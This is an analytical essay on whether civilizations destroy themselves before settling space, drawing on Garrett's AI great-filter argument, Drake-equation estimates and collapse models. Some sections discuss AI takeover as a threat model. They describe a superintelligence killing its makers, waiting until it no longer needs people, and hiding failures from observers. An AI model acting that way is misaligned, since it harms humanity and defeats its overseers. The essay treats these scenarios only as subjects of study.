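Blanco and colleagues used ten imagined futures for humanity, each lasting 1,000 years, to model what might follow a global collapse. In each, technology grows by a fixed amount every year while a stock of resources shrinks. The civilization collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. It loses some of its technology, stays inactive for a set number of years and then starts again with part of its original stock. Blanco and colleagues ran each future 200 times with slightly different values. The table shows seven of the ten, with the resource times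 calculated from their starting values.

| Future | Years until resources run out | Inactive years after a collapse | Share of stock restored | Average number of collapses | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Never | – | – | 0 | 100% |
| Out of Eden | Never | – | – | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 20 | 80% | 0 in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | 70 | 35% | 1.5 | 91% |
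| Ouroboros | 615 | 70 | 35% | 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | 267 | 60 | 20% | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 240 | 100 | 10% | 6.6 | 38% |

The remaining three (a surveillance state, a lawless competitive society and a high-technology society with frequent disasters) also collapsed in every run. The surveillance state collapsed nearly ten times per run on average.

The worst result in the table comes from Living with the Land, where resources last 240 years. Each collapse then brings 100 inactive years, and the restored stock lasts only 24. Six of these cycles fit into the remaining 760 of the 1,000 years, so the society is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38% of the time. Blanco and colleagues estimate how long a civilization is detectable from its active years, which gives about 380 years here instead of 1,000. Some pollution would stay visible after activity stops. The refrigerant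 CFC-12, for example, remains in the air for about 140 years.

In most futures, the results were most sensitive to how fast the society used its resource stock and how much of it the society regained. The exception was the society with frequent disasters, where a random hazard of 0.5% a year mattered more. The ranking of these factors also depends on the outcome measured. In Living with the Land, restoring 80% of the stock would raise active time to 70%, but cutting the pause from 100 years to five would raise it to about 86%.

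Blanco and colleagues chose the values to fit their stories rather than basing them on observations. They gave Living with the Land, supposedly a low-impact society, the fastest resource use of all ten. More importantly, the model always allows the civilization to recover, so we can't use it to learn whether a real one would.

The model counts a civilization as active whenever it has resources, however little technology it has left, so a society can recover in the model without regaining its technology. In Living with the Land, only 20% of technology survives each collapse, and the 24 active years that follow are too short to rebuild the rest. By the last cycles, technology is at less than a fifth of its starting level. In Ouroboros, where 60% survives and the active periods are longer, technology ends the 1,000 years close to its starting level. Neither society gets much closer to reaching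 the stars. But the model adds the same amount of technology every year, whereas survivors with books and working examples could probably relearn old methods faster than their ancestors invented them.

### Could industry begin a second time?

The strongest reason to expect a permanent collapse is that the first industrial society has used the fuels that were easiest to reach. Edwin Drake's 1859 oil well in Pennsylvania was 21 metres deep, while many oil companies now drill under more than a kilometre of water. Survivors without modern equipment could not reach this deepwater oil.

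The world has more than a trillion tonnes of known coal reserves, over a century's supply at the present rate of use, and some of it lies close enough to the surface for simple mining. A collapse this century would leave coal for rebuilding industry, but a collapse after several more centuries of burning it might not. Survivors could also use running water, which powered many early textile mills, and charcoal, which some Brazilian companies still use to make iron. The wood for charcoal grows slowly and competes with food for land, so an industry that relied on it would probably be smaller and take longer to develop.

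Metals are less of a problem because using them does not destroy them. Copper ore typically contains less than 1% copper, while the wiring in a ruined city is almost pure copper. Iron rusts, but people can smelt the rust back into iron. Fertilizer may be harder to replace, since much of the phosphorus that farmers spread on fields eventually washes into the sea.

Knowledge could be as scarce as fuel. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) sets out what survivors would need to know to rebuild farming, medicine and industry, and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds more than a million seed samples. Blanco and colleagues point out that such stores help only if people can find and understand them. People who had read how to make steel might still be unable to make it, and after a gap of several generations, no one with experience would be left to teach them.

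These obstacles could delay a second rise by centuries or millennia, but none clearly rules it out. The odds of recovery might be worse on a planet that never had coal, or better on one where forests grew faster.

Recovery matters because it gives a civilization another chance. Let s be the chance that it founds an independent settlement on another world before its next collapse, and q the chance that a collapse is permanent. If both stay the same each time, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

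s ÷ (s + q − sq)

If a civilization has a 10% chance of succeeding before each collapse, and half of all collapses are permanent, its chance of ever succeeding is 18%. If only one collapse in 100 is permanent, that chance rises to 92%, although success may take many attempts and thousands of years. Even if every collapse were permanent, one civilization in ten would succeed before its first.

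## Whether collapse would come before other worlds are settled

The fourth premise is that a civilization suffers a lasting global collapse before it has a settlement that can survive without the home planet. To explain the silence, this must happen on nearly every inhabited world. The astronomer Michael Garrett argues that we should expect collapse to come first because AI develops much faster than the ability to live in space.

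### AI moves faster than settlement

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett assumes that technological civilizations arise in the Milky Way. He expects all of them to develop AI early, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Progress in AI depends mainly on computing and information, so it speeds up as chips and data improve, and AI systems may come to design their own successors. Settling other worlds involves limits that better software does not remove, such as energy needs, the strength of materials and the settlers' physical health. Garrett cites predictions that machines could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries.

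Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. Before superintelligence exists, rival groups will probably use AI as a weapon, and its fast decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligence might see people as a nuisance because they use energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, since an AI would gain little from bodies that are slow, fragile and hard to maintain. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that science fiction had explored dangerous machine intelligence long before Garrett.

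He expects the same timetable on every inhabited world, but the order of inventions may vary. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 with a guidance computer that had about four kilobytes of working memory. Some species may also have nearer neighbours to settle. The star TRAPPIST-1 has seven planets of roughly Earth's size, and some of them pass within a few Earth-Moon distances of each other. Mars, at its closest, is about 140 times as far from us as the Moon. Nobody knows whether anything lives around TRAPPIST-1, but a civilization there could start settling other worlds with much simpler spacecraft.

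### How Garrett gets one or two civilizations

Garrett puts his scenario into the Drake equation. He multiplies the first three factors, then the next three, and obtains

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

If civilizations stay detectable for 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two of them at any time.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable planets formed per year (R × fp × ne) | 0.1 | Astronomy, relatively well established |
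| Fraction that produce a detectable civilization (fl × fi × fc) | 0.1 | Optimistic guess; biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller |
| Longevity (L) | 100–200 years | Assumption that AI causes a disaster before settlement |

Garrett chose the short lifetime as an input to fit his scenario, and no observation of other civilizations supports it. Short lifetimes would be compatible with the silence, but so would long ones if civilizations rarely arise. If the second input were one in 100,000 instead of one in ten, civilizations could last a million years and the galaxy would still contain only one at a time.

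Radio searches cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Garrett notes that today's large telescopes cover only a tiny part of the sky at once, and that radio leakage like Earth's would be hard to detect even from nearby stars. The searches would probably have missed 100 civilizations as easily as two, and 100 would imply that civilizations last 10,000 years.

Garrett's estimate also requires practically all civilizations to meet disaster before settling other worlds. At his rate of 0.01 new civilizations a year, 50 million would have appeared over the past five billion years. If just one had stayed detectable for a billion years, it would have raised the average detectable lifetime by 20 years. Ten would have raised it by 200 years, which is as much as Garrett's highest value for L.

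### How soon people could live without Earth

In 2016 Hawking said that humanity would not establish self-sustaining colonies in space for at least a hundred years, and would have to be very careful in the meantime. He thought a disaster on Earth was unlikely in any given year but nearly certain within the next thousand or ten thousand years. If "nearly certain" means 99% and the risk is the same every year, the chance of disaster in the first century is 37% using the thousand-year figure and 4.5% using the ten-thousand-year figure. On either figure, most civilizations like ours would get through that century without such a disaster.

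Garrett's figures leave less time. Humanity has been detectable for about 100 years, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would mean that we collapse within the next century. If colonies need at least another century, collapse would come first.

Ivliev considers a stage that might come sooner, which he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilization reaches it when it can send probes to nearby stars and its AI-run machines can build, repair and extend factories and computers away from the home planet with little help. He places this stage roughly 50 to 200 years ahead of us and calls the estimate heuristic. If collapse is equally likely at any time in the next 100 years, Ivliev's stage is equally likely at any time in his range, and the two dates are independent, the stage would come before collapse in about 8% of cases. That would be about four million of Garrett's 50 million civilizations.

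The dates of collapse and settlement are probably not independent, because the same AI that endangers a civilization could help it settle space. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling space. Ivliev points to plans that SpaceX and its partners announced in 2026 for a chip factory, with most of its output intended for orbit, and for up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. He treats these as commercial ambitions that may fail. Revenue from the data centres could pay for rockets, robots and factories that settlers would need, though the data centres themselves would not support a human settlement.

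Living without Earth is far harder than reaching another planet. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, and they still depend on cargo from the ground. In 1991, eight people began a two-year attempt to live on what they could grow and recycle inside Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. Oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more. NASA's Perseverance rover has made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, but only 122 grams, enough for one person for about three and a half hours.

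Nobody knows how many people a settlement would need to survive on its own. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated a minimum of 110 for survival on Mars under favourable assumptions, while Elon Musk has spoken of a million for a self-sustaining city. Much of the difference comes from what the settlers must make for themselves. A small group might grow food and repair simple tools, but if it relied on computers to run its air supply, it would eventually need new chips. Better robots could reduce the number of people needed.

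### Which disasters stay on one planet

Garrett recommends settling other worlds partly because, if AI destroyed the population of one planet, people elsewhere might survive and learn from the failure. He also suggests that people could test advanced AI at isolated outposts without endangering everyone. Both benefits depend on how well distance would keep the harm from spreading.

| Danger | Protection from distance | How it could still spread |
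|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | A voyage of six months or more acts as a quarantine | An infection that stays hidden for longer than the voyage |
| Nuclear war on one planet | Fallout and soot stay there | Enemies attack each other's settlements |
| Loss of food or industry | A self-sufficient settlement can carry on | The settlement still needs some imported part |
| Hostile AI | Little, since a radio message reaches Mars within 22 minutes | The AI copies itself or takes over machines by radio |
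| Interplanetary weapons | Some time to see them coming | They are built to cross the distance |

Deudney's worry about colonies concerns the last of these dangers, which settlement itself would create.

How much protection a civilization gains by settling other worlds depends on what share of disasters can reach every settlement. Suppose a single planet has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year, and a fifth of the possible disasters would spread to all the others. However many worlds people settle, the yearly risk of losing everything is at least 0.02%. Settlement then raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years from one in 22,000 to at most 14%. If nine-tenths of the disasters could spread, it would raise the chance to only one in 8,100 at most.

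Settling other worlds therefore protects a civilization well against pandemics and local wars, but poorly against the superintelligence that Garrett fears most. An outpost used to test AI would be isolated only if it sent nothing home, not even the test results. To learn from a failure there, people on other worlds would also need to understand what had gone wrong, and a clever AI might hide it.

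Hostile AI is a difficult case for the self-destruction argument. An AI that could find and destroy every settlement would have to travel through space and keep itself running there, so it could also spread to other stars.

### When the AI outlives its makers

Garrett himself writes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy despite the long journeys. If a superintelligence killed its makers and then spread this way, a new expanding civilization would have replaced the old one. The makers' extinction would therefore not explain why we detect no other civilizations unless something also stopped the machines.

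AI and the people who built it could perish together, as in Garrett's nuclear war. AI would have to be powerful enough to help start the war but still unable to survive without people. That stage might last only a few decades. AI would also be only the trigger, and nuclear weapons would destroy the civilization, so survivors could probably rebuild.

Machines might also stop because nobody is left to maintain them. Today's AI systems need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and most data centres would lose power within days or weeks if everyone died. A short-sighted system might therefore kill the people it depended on and then fail. A superintelligence would have good reason to wait until it could manage without people, and Garrett finds it hard to imagine that one would need its makers. But Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*,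 doubts that language models can develop into superintelligence, because they do not sense and act in the physical world.

A surviving AI might not expand. It could finish its task and stop, or build ever denser computers at home. Some writers have suggested that it might wait until the universe is colder, when computing would take less energy. But if Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, it would probably expand, since more resources would help a system with almost any unfinished goal. Even a system with modest aims might send out probes to look for threats.

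Each reply could be true of some civilizations. But if all of Garrett's 50 million civilizations ended in an AI takeover, and at least one reply applied to 99.9% of them, that would still leave 50,000 expanding machine civilizations, many with billions of years to reach us.

### Popov and Ivliev on what a rational AI would do

According to Ivliev, the Russian astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that AI could keep civilizations at home without destroying anyone. As a civilization becomes too complex for its members to manage, they hand over more of their strategic decisions to AI. If they wanted to spread through the galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI adviser would reject the plan. Rudolf Albrecht made a related suggestion in 1988, that the technology needed for space expansion might change people's motives for expanding. Popov's proposal is an alternative to the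 self-destruction argument, since a civilization that took such advice could live quietly for as long as its star could support it.

Ivliev agrees that an AI might see no point in a galactic empire, but he thinks that it would still want backups. What is rational depends on what one wants. A civilization that wants to protect its knowledge, preserve living things or study other planets has a reason to send small probes with archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material. He expresses this as

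pV > c

V is the value the civilization places on its long-term survival and heritage, p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy it if it had no backups elsewhere, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups would use.

The inequality leaves out the chance, b, that the backups would work. The condition should be pbV > c, with V and c measured in the same units. A civilization that cared mainly about its living members would gain little from an archive around another star, so its b would be close to zero. But the energy needed is also very low. Launching one of Ivliev's 10 kg probes every year at 1% of light speed would take an average of 1.4 megawatts before losses, or about one part in 14 million of humanity's current energy use.

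At that rate, a civilization could send one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, Ivliev estimates that the probes would occupy between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. They would be small, spend most of their time dormant and communicate rarely. The G-HAT survey found no galaxy obviously dominated by waste heat from engineering, but such probes would have been too faint for it to detect.

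Ivliev concludes that no old, stable civilization within reach of us developed autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. If any had, some would have chosen to expand, and he thinks their probes or other traces would probably be here. If he is right, civilizations usually fail before their machines can leave home, which would support the fourth premise.

However, the quieter the expansion Ivliev describes, the less he can infer from our not having noticed it. Searches for artifacts in the Solar System have barely begun, as he acknowledges, and a dormant 10 kg object on the Moon or an asteroid would be very hard to find. He considers the absence of old civilizations a better explanation than hidden probes because it does not require every civilization to conceal itself. But small probes could go unnoticed without anyone trying to hide them. Ivliev proposes searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits,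 and a thorough search that found nothing would make his conclusion much stronger.

### Probes that leave before the collapse

Ellery's argument adds a third date, the launch of the first self-replicating probe. After that launch, the probes would keep spreading even if their makers died a century later. Self-destruction can therefore explain the Fermi paradox only if it comes before the launch, which may be possible long before people can live on other worlds.

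Other researchers have put the interval between radio and starflight at a few hundred to a few thousand years. Ellery expects it to be shorter. He thinks interstellar propulsion could become practical within half a century, and that self-replicating machines may arrive even sooner. His forecast is optimistic, and he is an engineer who works on such machines. Nobody has yet built one that can copy itself completely from raw materials, including its computer chips.

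The probes would not need to be very reliable. Suppose each tries to make and send three successors, and each successor has a 40% chance of arriving and working. Each probe then produces an average of 1.2 working successors, so the population can grow. A line that starts with one working probe still has a 56% chance of dying out, usually in its first few generations. If the makers start with ten such probes, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.3%.

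Sagan and Newman feared that self-replicating probes would multiply out of control and consume the galaxy, and argued that wise civilizations would never build them. Ellery answers that engineers could use error-correcting codes to prevent harmful changes and set a maximum number of generations. That maximum would also limit how far the probes could travel. If each generation travelled ten light-years, crossing the galaxy would take about 10,000 generations. A cautious civilization might set a limit far below that, so the probes that travelled farthest would come from careless civilizations.

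### Regulate AI or speed it up

Garrett wants strict worldwide regulation of AI, which would postpone the disaster, and faster progress towards settlement. If the hazard is constant, halving the yearly risk has the same effect as halving the number of years of exposure. At 1% a year for 200 years, for example, a civilization has a 14% chance of reaching independence, and either change would raise that to 37%.

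The two policies can also conflict. If regulation cut the risk to a third but doubled the time needed, because settlers had to manage with weaker AI, the chance would rise only to 26%. Garrett does not discuss this trade-off, although he expects AI to help with settlement. He considers regulation the most urgent remedy, but he thinks effective regulation will be very difficult and perhaps impossible, since some countries will be tempted to break the rules and AI will change faster than the rules do.

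In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper published by the economics institute IZA a year before Garrett's, Naudé (2023) recommends developing AI faster. His main concern is alien AI. He expects any advanced civilization we meet to be a machine intelligence, perhaps millions of years ahead of us, and argues that we may need powerful AI of our own to detect it and defend ourselves. He also recommends sustained economic growth, to pay for AI and expansion into space, and more research on the Fermi paradox.

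Naudé bases part of his case on a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears the signal can reply, stay silent or strike. If the aliens strike, Earth loses everything and they get a positive payoff, because they have removed a possible future enemy. They gain nothing by replying or staying silent, so their best choice is to strike, and Earth should keep quiet. But this result depends on the assumed payoffs. If a strike risked exposing the aliens to somebody stronger, or if they could gain more from exchanging knowledge, they might do better to reply. Naudé calls the work a thought experiment and accepts that people may wrongly attribute human fears to machines.

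Naudé's timetable also gives little reason to rush AI development. He cites an estimate by Hanson that humanity might meet an expanding alien civilization in about 500 million years. Delaying AI by a century to make it safer would use one five-millionth of that time. The case for speed would be stronger if hostile machines were already nearby, but Naudé has no evidence that they are.

Naudé also makes an argument that doesn't depend on aliens: without economic growth, politics could become a struggle over fixed resources, making conflict more likely, and a civilization might never be able to pay for a settlement. Garrett also needs growth to pay for settlement, so they disagree mainly about AI. Faster development would improve a civilization's chances only if it shortened the time to independence by a larger factor than it raised the yearly risk during that time.

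## Whether self-destruction can account for a silent sky

The argument's fifth premise is that nearly every civilization collapses before it settles other stars. The more civilizations have arisen, the smaller the share that can escape collapse if the argument is to explain a silent sky.

### How many would have to fail

If M civilizations arise and each fails with probability q, the expected number of survivors is

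M(1 − q)

With 10,000 civilizations and a failure rate of 99%, the expected number of survivors is 100. It falls below one only if more than 99.99% fail. If M civilizations fail independently, each with probability q, the chance that none survives is q^M, or about e^(−M(1−q)). This chance is only 37% when the expected number of survivors is one. The last column of the table gives the failure rate that would make silence 95% likely.

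| Civilizations that arise | Survivors if 99% fail | Failure rate that leaves one survivor on average | Failure rate for a 95% chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.99% | 99.9995% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 99.9999% | 99.999995% |
| 50 million (Garrett's earlier figures) | 500,000 | 99.999998% | 99.9999999% |

If few civilizations ever arise, self-destruction doesn't have to be as common to explain a silent sky. If only ten arose and 90% destroyed themselves, one would be left on average, but the rarity of civilizations would then explain most of the silence.

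Self-destruction could also be one obstacle among several, since Hanson's filter can be spread over many steps. Suppose 99% of civilizations destroy themselves, 99% of the rest never want to leave home, and 99% of those that set out fail on the way. Only one in a million would then expand, and self-destruction would contribute no more to the silence than either of the other obstacles.

### Common causes and separate accidents

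In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) prefers explanations that need few independent causes, a principle he calls non-exclusivity. A single gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from an exploding or merging star, might cause mass extinctions across a large part of the galaxy. A nuclear war affects only the planet where it happens, so such wars would have to occur separately on every inhabited world to silence the galaxy. He considers this the main weakness of self-destruction as an explanation.

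Defenders of this explanation reply that the causes of self-destruction arise separately on each planet but are alike. Uranium splits in the same way on every planet, and any species that evolved by natural selection descends from successful competitors. Cooper's argument about genetics and von Hoerner's about aggression both take this form.

But civilizations that face the same danger can still have different luck. Suppose 10,000 identical civilizations each face ten false alarms as serious as Petrov's, and each alarm has an even chance of starting a war that ends the civilization. About ten of them would survive.

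Real civilizations would also differ in biology and politics. Some would have more varied immune systems, for example, or a single government with no rival to strike first. These exceptions matter most because any survivors would come from them. If 99% of 10,000 civilizations were certain to fail and the rest had an even chance of surviving, about 50 would survive.

Self-destruction therefore has to work almost like a law of nature to explain the silence. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a law that dooms every civilization and a 90% chance to each civilization independently having a 99% chance of failing. With 10,000 civilizations, independent failures would leave the galaxy silent about twice in 10⁴⁴ cases, so silence would be overwhelming evidence for the law over independent failures. It gives us no reason to prefer the law to rarity, because a galaxy in which civilizations hardly ever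 arise would be silent too.

One civilization's dangerous invention could be a common cause of the silence. In the "deadly probes" hypothesis, which Ćirković also reviews, a single early civilization releases self-replicating machines that destroy any other civilizations they find, either by design or after a copying error. The astronomer David Brin concluded in 1983 that this was one of only two explanations that fit both the observations and non-exclusivity. The hypothesis has to explain why the probes have left Earth alone. They might be waiting for radio signals, and ours have travelled only about 100 light-years.

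### A growth law for every civilization

The most detailed attempt to find a common law comes from research on cities. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from the finding that wages, patents, crime and disease grow faster than a city's population. They use a growth equation that the physicist Luís Bettencourt and his colleagues published in 2007:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

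N is the population, Y₀N^β is the supply of resources, R is the amount needed to maintain one person and E is the amount needed to add one. For many social measures β is about 1.2, so a city twice as large produces about 2.3 times as much. When β is above 1, the population in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. A real city would run out of resources first, unless an innovation changed the conditions and restarted the growth curve.

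Each restart leads to another crisis, and the time between crises is proportional to 1/N^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a tenfold increase in population shortens that time by 37%. A city could in theory keep innovating forever, but it would have less and less time for each innovation. If β were above 2, the remaining intervals would add up to a finite time, so growth could not continue beyond a definite date.

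Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one global city and that exchanges between AI systems could raise β further. A civilization of this kind eventually misses a deadline and collapses, which they call burnout. It can avoid this if it recognizes the problem early enough and gives up growth for stability, which they call homeostatic awakening. They cite the protection of the ozone layer, cuts in nuclear arsenals and the 1982 moratorium on whaling as small awakenings. Neither outcome leads to expansion through the galaxy, so the share of civilizations that awaken doesn't affect the silence. The distribution of L in the Drake equation would have two peaks, one for civilizations that burn out and one for those that stabilize.

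This answers Ćirković's objection better than a list of possible wars does, because every civilization would face the same growth problem whatever its weapons. But it depends on applying an equation for cities to a whole planet. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, warn that a pattern found at one level often fails at another. For example, comparisons between countries once suggested that dietary fat causes breast cancer, but studies of individuals found no relationship.

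Even cities do not all follow the pattern. Jackson and Criado-Perez cite a β of 0.87 for crime in Indian cities, compared with values above 1 in the United States and some Latin American countries. Societies at different stages can also learn from each other's crises, as other countries did from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Jackson and Criado-Perez need to show only that some civilizations could keep growing, since a few would be enough to break the silence.

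World trends also count against the idea of a global city. Von Hoerner used almost the same equation, with β equal to 2 and no upkeep, to forecast an infinite population in 2026, and the forecast failed. An equation with β above 1 predicts faster growth as the world becomes larger and better connected, but energy use grew by about 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015 and by only 2% a year from 1975 to 2015, according to Mullan and Haqq-Misra. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence for their hypothesis yet and ask for global data to test it.

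### Ranges instead of best guesses

All these explanations assume that many civilizations should have arisen. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this expectation comes largely from misusing the Drake equation. People choose one best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses, as if they knew every value exactly.

In a simplified example, nine factors determine the chance that a civilization arises around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

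Sandberg and colleagues then repeatedly drew each factor at random from its whole range. The galaxy was empty in 21% of cases. The average was still 100 civilizations, but a minority of crowded galaxies raised it, and the median was only about nine. A few low factors in the same draw are enough to leave a galaxy empty, and a calculation that uses nine best guesses omits that possibility.

They applied the same method to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random. The average was 53 million civilizations in the galaxy and the median was 100, yet 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one. In 10%, civilizations were so rare that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

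In the second calculation they chose ranges to reflect what scientists actually know.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Suitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction on which life appears | From a rate with a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten |
| Fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
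| Fraction that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Longevity in years | 100 to 10 billion |

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives each factor in the Drake equation a range of possible values. It treats every power of ten within a range as equally likely, except for the origin of life. That factor has a very wide spread because nobody knows how the first living things formed, how much suitable material a planet offers or how often the necessary reactions happen. The average result is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The paper puts the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. If an empty galaxy was about as likely as not from the start, the silence needs no special explanation.

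When Sandberg and colleagues next took the silence into account, their estimate of the chance that we are alone rose to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on the absence of signals from 1,000 nearby stars, and the high ones on the absence of settlers.

Sandberg and colleagues also looked at how the silence changes the estimate for each factor. The median fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while median longevity fell by about half at most. The silence mainly lowers the estimate for the factor we know least about. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out, and that pessimism about our survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

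Part of this result follows from the settlement model. The formula for the absence of settlers uses the number of civilizations that have ever arisen and assumes that each would have settled the galaxy given enough time. Longevity cancels out, so the absence of settlers cannot count as evidence that civilizations are short-lived. The 99.6% figure therefore assumes that civilizations do not destroy themselves before they expand. The calculations based on missing signals allow longevity to vary, and its estimated value fell only slightly or by about half.

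Sandberg and colleagues say that the conclusion could also change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten. Finding life that began independently on another planet would narrow it considerably. Until then, we don't need self-destruction to explain the silence, though it may be common.

### Simulations and limits based on short lives

Some models seem to give self-destruction a larger role. In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated Sun-like stars and their Earth-like planets across the Milky Way's history. They varied how easily life begins, how long intelligence takes to evolve and how likely intelligent life is to annihilate itself. The likelihood of self-annihilation had by far the greatest effect on the number of civilizations.

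| Chance of self-annihilation per million years | Highest number of civilizations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 to 8.7 million |
| 50% | 1,117 to 10,455 |
| 99% | 25 to 105 |

These are chances for each million-year step, not for a civilization's whole life. If the risk is spread evenly over the step, a 99% chance of annihilation corresponds to an average lifetime of about 217,000 years. Cai and colleagues call this an extreme case, but that lifetime is far longer than those in von Hoerner's or Garrett's scenarios. A civilization with an average lifetime of 5,000 years would have about a one in 10⁸⁷ chance of surviving a single step.

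Cai and colleagues also found that if the risk of self-destruction were 10% per step or higher, most civilizations would be less than ten million years old, which they suggest makes them hard to observe. But Hart estimated that colonists could cross most of the galaxy in less than a million years. The simulation does not include travel between stars, so it cannot test whether such civilizations would have reached us.

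The ranking of the factors is also doubtful. In the simulation without self-annihilation, making life a million times slower to begin reduced the number of civilizations by only 11% to 21%. By Cai and colleagues' own formula, life at the slower rate would begin on only about 0.5% of planets in five billion years, so the number should have fallen about 200-fold. Their range for the origin of life is also tiny compared with the one Sandberg and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues don't estimate how likely self-annihilation is, so their model shows what would follow from a high risk but gives no reason to expect one.

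The upper limit of about 5,000 years on a civilization's typical lifespan comes from a much simpler calculation. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, write the number of civilizations as

N = (Earth-like planets) × f × L ÷ (years for which a planet can support life)

Here f is the fraction of those planets on which a technological civilization ever arises. They assume a million planets, five billion years of habitability and an f of 1, which means every planet eventually produces a civilization. For N to be at most one, L must be at most 5,000 years.

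| Earth-like planets | f | Upper limit on L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 5,000 years |
| 250,000 | 1 | 20,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5 million years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 5 billion years |

The figure of 250,000 planets is the central value of an estimate that Rahvar and Rouhani cite, which ranges from about 10,000 to more than seven million. The value of f matters even more. They justify an f of 1 by arguing that life began early on Earth and that evolution tends to produce greater complexity. But they also estimate that Earth has had about a billion species, and only one of them has built a technological civilization, which is weak support for treating technology as inevitable. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that a smaller f would allow civilizations to last much longer, and they describe their result as a constraint, not a prediction.

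An expected number of one does not mean that we are alone, either. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) treats civilizations as appearing and disappearing at random and takes into account that we already know of one. If r is the birth rate divided by the death rate of a single civilization, the chance that at least one other exists is

1 − r/(e^r − 1)

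When r is 1, this is 42%. Two civilizations on opposite sides of the galaxy could easily miss each other. Rahvar and Rouhani find that even in their optimistic case, lifetimes of up to about 100,000 years are compatible with the silence.

### Civilizations that outgrow our instruments

Garrett has since proposed a way for civilizations to disappear from view without dying. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, assumes that our instruments can detect technology only between a lowest level, Kmin, and a highest level, Kmax. Below Kmin the signals are too weak, and above Kmax they use methods we do not know about. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, a civilization stays detectable for

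τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) ÷ α

Garrett takes Kmax to be a million times Kmin, which is about 20 doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, α is about 0.028 per year and the detectable period is about 500 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to five years, α is about 0.14 and the period is 100 years. At Garrett's earlier rate of one new civilization per century, the galaxy would contain five detectable civilizations in the first case and one in the second, even if every civilization lived for a billion years.

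The range of detectable technology matters much less than the speed of progress. Making the range 1,000 times wider would add only ten doublings, or 50 years in the faster case. Physical limits or a society's own choice might slow progress. Old beacons might also keep transmitting after their builders had moved on.

The formula could reasonably explain why we detect no radio signals, since Earth's own transmissions are already changing in this way. It does not explain why we see no settlers or probes. Better technology also cannot remove waste heat. Garrett therefore recommends searching for waste heat and giant structures as well as broadband radio signals. If civilizations routinely reached that scale, his formula would not explain a failure to detect them.

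### Slow growth

Hart assumed that colonies would keep founding more colonies, as people had done on Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum reply in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) that exponential growth uses up resources and cannot last, so civilizations either slow their growth or collapse. On this view, the silence rules out only civilizations that keep growing fast. The paper cites human societies that have not expanded exponentially, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, and the slowing growth of the world's population. One of its main examples of collapse is Easter Island, but recent evidence contradicts the claim that the island's population crashed.

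The solution does not require civilizations to die out, and a slow-growing one could still settle a few neighbouring systems. But even very slow growth can fill the galaxy: a civilization that doubled its number of settled systems every 135 million years would occupy more than 100 billion of them after five billion years. A civilization would have to stop expanding almost completely to stay out of sight for that long.

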